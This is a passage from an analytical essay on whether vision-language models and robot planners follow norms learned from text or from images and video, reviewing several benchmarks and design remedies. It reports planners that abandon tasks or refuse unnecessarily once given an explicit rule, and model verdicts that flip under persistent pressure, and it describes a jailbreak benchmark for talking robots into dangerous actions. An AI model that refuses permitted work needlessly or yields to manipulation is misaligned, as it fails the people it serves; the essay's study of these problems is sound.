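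The results for trolley problems with several changes are less reliable. The match fell to 84% for LLaMA-3.2-90B and 67% for GPT-4o mini, partly because the models sometimes refused to copy the text. When a model refused, the researchers gave it the correct text in caption mode, which gave that mode an advantage unrelated to vision.

Another difficulty is that the caption-mode instructions have the model describe the moral dilemma in detail, including its consequences and the conflict it involves, so it has a written analysis when it decides. In image mode, it must answer yes or no immediately. Part of the apparent effect of vision may therefore come from the lack of a written analysis.

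A simple control would be to show the model the short text-mode description as an image, printed on a blank background. If the number of lives still didn't affect LLaMA-3.2-90B's choices, the cause would be reading the dilemma through the vision encoder. If it did, the game scene would be the more likely cause.

Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers mostly text, which leaves judgements about pictures less protected. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused 1.06% of one set of dilemmas in text mode and 0.51% in image mode, but these rates are too low to be strong evidence. The suggestion also seems at odds with unlearning experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which training on text alone greatly reduced harmful answers to pictures. Both could be right if the ability to recognise a plainly harmful request transfers to pictures more easily than the ability to weigh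 ten lives against one.

The models are also dated, and they were tested on runaway-trolley scenes drawn like a computer game, which are unlike what robots usually see. We can therefore infer little from the results about how today's robots would treat a colleague's mug. But the results do show that a model's good answer to a written question doesn't guarantee a good answer to a picture.

### When the model ignores what the picture shows

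The usual failure is the opposite in *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with more everyday situations. It pairs 8,444 pictures with 21,977 written actions, so most pictures serve as the setting for several actions. Three people rated how acceptable each action was in its setting, from 1 to 5, and recorded whether they had judged from the text, the picture or both.

One action is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated. The description alone sounds risky, but the picture shows a concerned older adult and someone who is clearly too hot, in a public place in daytime. People rated the action neutral. Another action paired with the same picture, pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, is bad whatever the picture shows.

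The picture contributed to people's judgement in 82% of the scenarios, but the models used it much less. They scored a high 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking across scenarios. But when Park and colleagues compared two actions that shared a picture and differed by at least a point in average rating, the models picked the more acceptable one only 53–62% of the time, where guessing would get about 50%. The models' explanations often mentioned the picture, yet removing it rarely changed their rating, even when the explanation seemed to depend on it.

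The benchmark has some limitations. Image generators made the pictures, and the raters were English speakers from the US and UK. The rating software also asked raters to reconsider when they disagreed with a VLM by a point or more. This could have pulled their ratings towards the VLM's, in which case the models' scores, though low, would if anything be too high.

The two benchmarks' results are more compatible than they first seem. In the Moral Dilemma Simulation's image mode, nearly everything the model needs is in the picture, and some models make poor use of facts that they use well in text. In MM-SCALE, the action is described in text and only its setting is shown in a picture, and the models judge the action while largely disregarding the setting. A robot's situation is closer to MM-SCALE's, since it receives "fetch the mug" in words but the jacket on the chair only through the camera.

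A model's verdict can also change under pressure. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, where "backbone" means firmness, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change the moral verdicts of 23 VLMs with misleading text, persistent disagreement and marks added to pictures. None of these altered the relevant facts, but on average 40.3% of verdicts flipped. Manipulating the text flipped 41–64% of verdicts, depending on the method and topic, while manipulating the picture flipped 12–27%. The methods weren't matched for strength, so this doesn't prove that text has more influence in general. But a robot might recognise that the mug isn't free to take and still give in if its owner keeps insisting that it is.

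A model can seem to apply different norms to text and video because it has misinterpreted the video. Wachowiak and colleagues asked GPT-4 how a robot should communicate after various incidents, such as dropping a box. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.82 when it was given a written description and 0.57 when it was given video frames and a transcript. But it described only half of the videos correctly. In one that it misinterpreted, a robot drives between two people who are talking and forces them to step back. A model can't apply a norm against this intrusion if it hasn't detected it, so researchers should check how a model interpreted a video before concluding that it applies different norms to what it sees.

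### A planner that says no and an arm that carries on

Gemini Robotics 2 divides the work between two networks. According to Parada, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a VLA turns each step into movement. The UA.News report *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes the same division in the later version. The planner runs the VLA through tool calls, which are requests that one program sends to another.

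This arrangement puts most of the responsibility for norms on the planner. In its safety notes for the on-robot version of the VLA, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining VLAs with a reasoning model for "high-level semantic safety". It also considers it an advantage that the VLA outputs only movements and so can't produce harmful text.

ASIMOV-Agentic, the benchmark Google DeepMind introduced with the system, tests how well the planner does this job. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls involving the VLA and can predict when a task is impossible. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives a fuller list: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically feasible and asking people for clarification. These are all abilities of the planner, but the VLA controls the path of the arm, so a robot could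 do well on all four and still reach across someone's face to get the mug.

With version 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, 1,500 prompts that test whether someone can talk a robot into a dangerous action. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8% for a system that uses the company's Gemini 4 Argon model and 73.5% for ER 2. These figures are second-hand and come from the developer's own test, so they are far from settled. They also measure only resistance to bad requests, while most breaches of manners begin with an innocent request.

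When a text-trained planner and a policy trained on demonstrations or video follow different norms, the norm that prevails depends on where in the process the two interact. The table is a deduction from how such systems work, and a particular robot may behave differently.

| Point in the process | What decides | Norm that should prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot moves | The planner accepts, refuses or asks | The planner's, if it notices that the norm applies |
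| The command | The planner's wording, or a mark on the image | Only as much of the planner's norm as the command expresses |
| During the movement | The policy | Habits from demonstrations or video |
| Interruption | The planner, watching the camera | The planner's, if it reacts in time |
| Limits on force or speed | A fixed controller | Whatever the engineers specified |

A norm is most easily lost in the command the planner sends to the VLA. The planner may have information that the mug is fragile and belongs to a colleague who is on the phone, but send only the words "pick up the blue mug". This command doesn't include an instruction to move quietly, and adding "quietly" helps only if the VLA has learned what quiet movement looks like.

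Interruption works best for conditions that are simple and easy to see. Google reports that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. A planner may be too slow to catch a quick movement of the arm.

A rough calculation shows how much the planner can do. Let b be the probability that the policy would break a norm if it received the usual command. Let r be the probability that the planner withholds or changes the command in those cases, and s the probability that it otherwise stops the movement in time. The norm is then broken at a rate of

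b (1 − r)(1 − s)

Suppose the demonstrators nearly always took mugs from desks, so b = 0.9, and the planner catches half the cases beforehand and a fifth of the rest during the movement. The robot then breaks the norm 36% of the time. For a norm about manner, such as slowing down near someone's hand, the command gives no reason to refuse, so r = 0 and the rate is 72%. Better demonstrations that lower b to 0.3 would reduce it to 24% with the same planner. These numbers are invented, but refusal should generally help against actions that are wrong in themselves and do little about acceptable actions done rudely.

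The policy can also be more careful than the planner. After training on refusals in *HazardArena*, π0 backed away from dangerous tasks that its instructions told it to do. In a layered system, the planner might treat that as a failed attempt and send the command again. Designers who want restraint in both the planner and the policy therefore need a way for the policy to signal that it stopped because the task was dangerous.

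### What each remedy costs

Designers who know that their footage contradicts a rule can filter the video, label it, train on the rule and the video together, or let a planner refuse. Each option has drawbacks, which are fairly easy to estimate in the stop sign example.

Filtering is simple, but it can throw away most of the data. Suppose that one in 200 clips at stop signs shows a full stop (Tesla's statistic is about drivers, not clips). To reach a training set in which 95% of the stops are complete, a team would have to discard about 99.5% of the clips, leaving 5,000 full stops and roughly 260 rolling ones from every million clips. The remaining clips might also be unusual. If people stop fully mainly when another car is coming, the set would contain few empty junctions, where drivers are most tempted to roll through. And a general filter for activity, like those used on the footage for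 Open-HumanWAM and NitroGen, could remove the full stops instead, because nothing moves during them.

Labelling lets the team keep the rolling-stop clips. As with π0.7's quality labels, the team marks each clip as a full or rolling stop and asks for full stops when the car is in use. The car can still learn from the rolling clips where to look for cyclists. A computer can label the stops from the car's speed, but labelling courtesy takes more work because somebody has to watch each clip and decide whether the driver was considerate, and people will disagree. The car also remains able to do the wrong thing, so its conduct depends on getting the right request every time.

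Training on both sources sounds like the natural compromise, but it can produce behaviour that matches neither. Let q be the share of full stops in the footage, p the probability that the policy stops fully, and λ the weight of an added term that rewards following the rule. The loss to minimise is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) − λ log p

and the best value is p = (q + λ)/(1 + λ). With q = 0.005 and equal weight for the rule and the footage (λ = 1), the car stops fully about half the time. That satisfies neither the law nor local custom, and drivers behind it can't predict what it will do. To stop fully 95% of the time, the rule has to weigh about 19 times as much as the footage.

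This assumes that the rule acts directly on the car's movements. If the rule appears only in text that the backbone learns to predict, it may have no influence on p. Researchers could check this by extending the blue-mug test with video of people breaking the invented rule. They could then vary the amounts of text and video to measure how much video it takes to override a written rule, or how much text it takes to override a habit shown in the video.

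Letting a planner refuse requires no change to the video or the policy, so it is probably the easiest remedy to add to an existing robot. But it can later cause delays and unnecessary refusals. In *NormAct*, some planners responded to an explicit rule by abandoning the task. A planner that deliberates for seconds would also be a strange choice for a stop sign, since a fixed rule could require a full stop before the line. Fixed rules handle exceptions poorly, though, such as a police officer waving traffic through.

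### When the written rule is the worse guide

Designers should probably follow the text on stop signs, because the rule protects people who can't tell what the driver intends, and because a car maker must answer to regulators. But they can't always follow the text, because a written rule can be out of date or too general, and many local courtesies have never been written down.

A planner can look up a local rule only if somebody has published it. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of a robot that finds the local recycling guidelines online before it sorts the rubbish. A robot won't find online that the mugs on the office windowsill are for everyone while the ones by the sink belong to the night shift, but it might learn this from a week of video from the kitchen. In an office where people share everything, a robot that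 follows the general rule and asks before touching any mug would soon annoy people.

The same goes for streets where parked cars leave room for only one lane. Drivers settle who goes first by slowing down, pulling in or flashing their lights, and the meaning of a flash varies from place to place. A self-driving car that relies only on the highway code may wait indefinitely or push ahead at the wrong moment. Local footage is a better source for these norms, provided that it shows how the other drivers responded.

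Designers could therefore choose between text and video separately for each norm. Where breaking a written rule could injure someone or take something from them, the agent should follow the rule even if the footage often shows people breaking it. Where the rule doesn't cover a case and the people affected seem content with what everyone does, video is the better evidence. The choice is harder when people tolerate a habit without approving of it, because footage can't show that they disapprove. In those cases, designers could show people clips of a robot following the rule and of the same robot following the habit, and ask which they would accept. The clips need to show a robot because people may not tolerate from it what they tolerate from each other.
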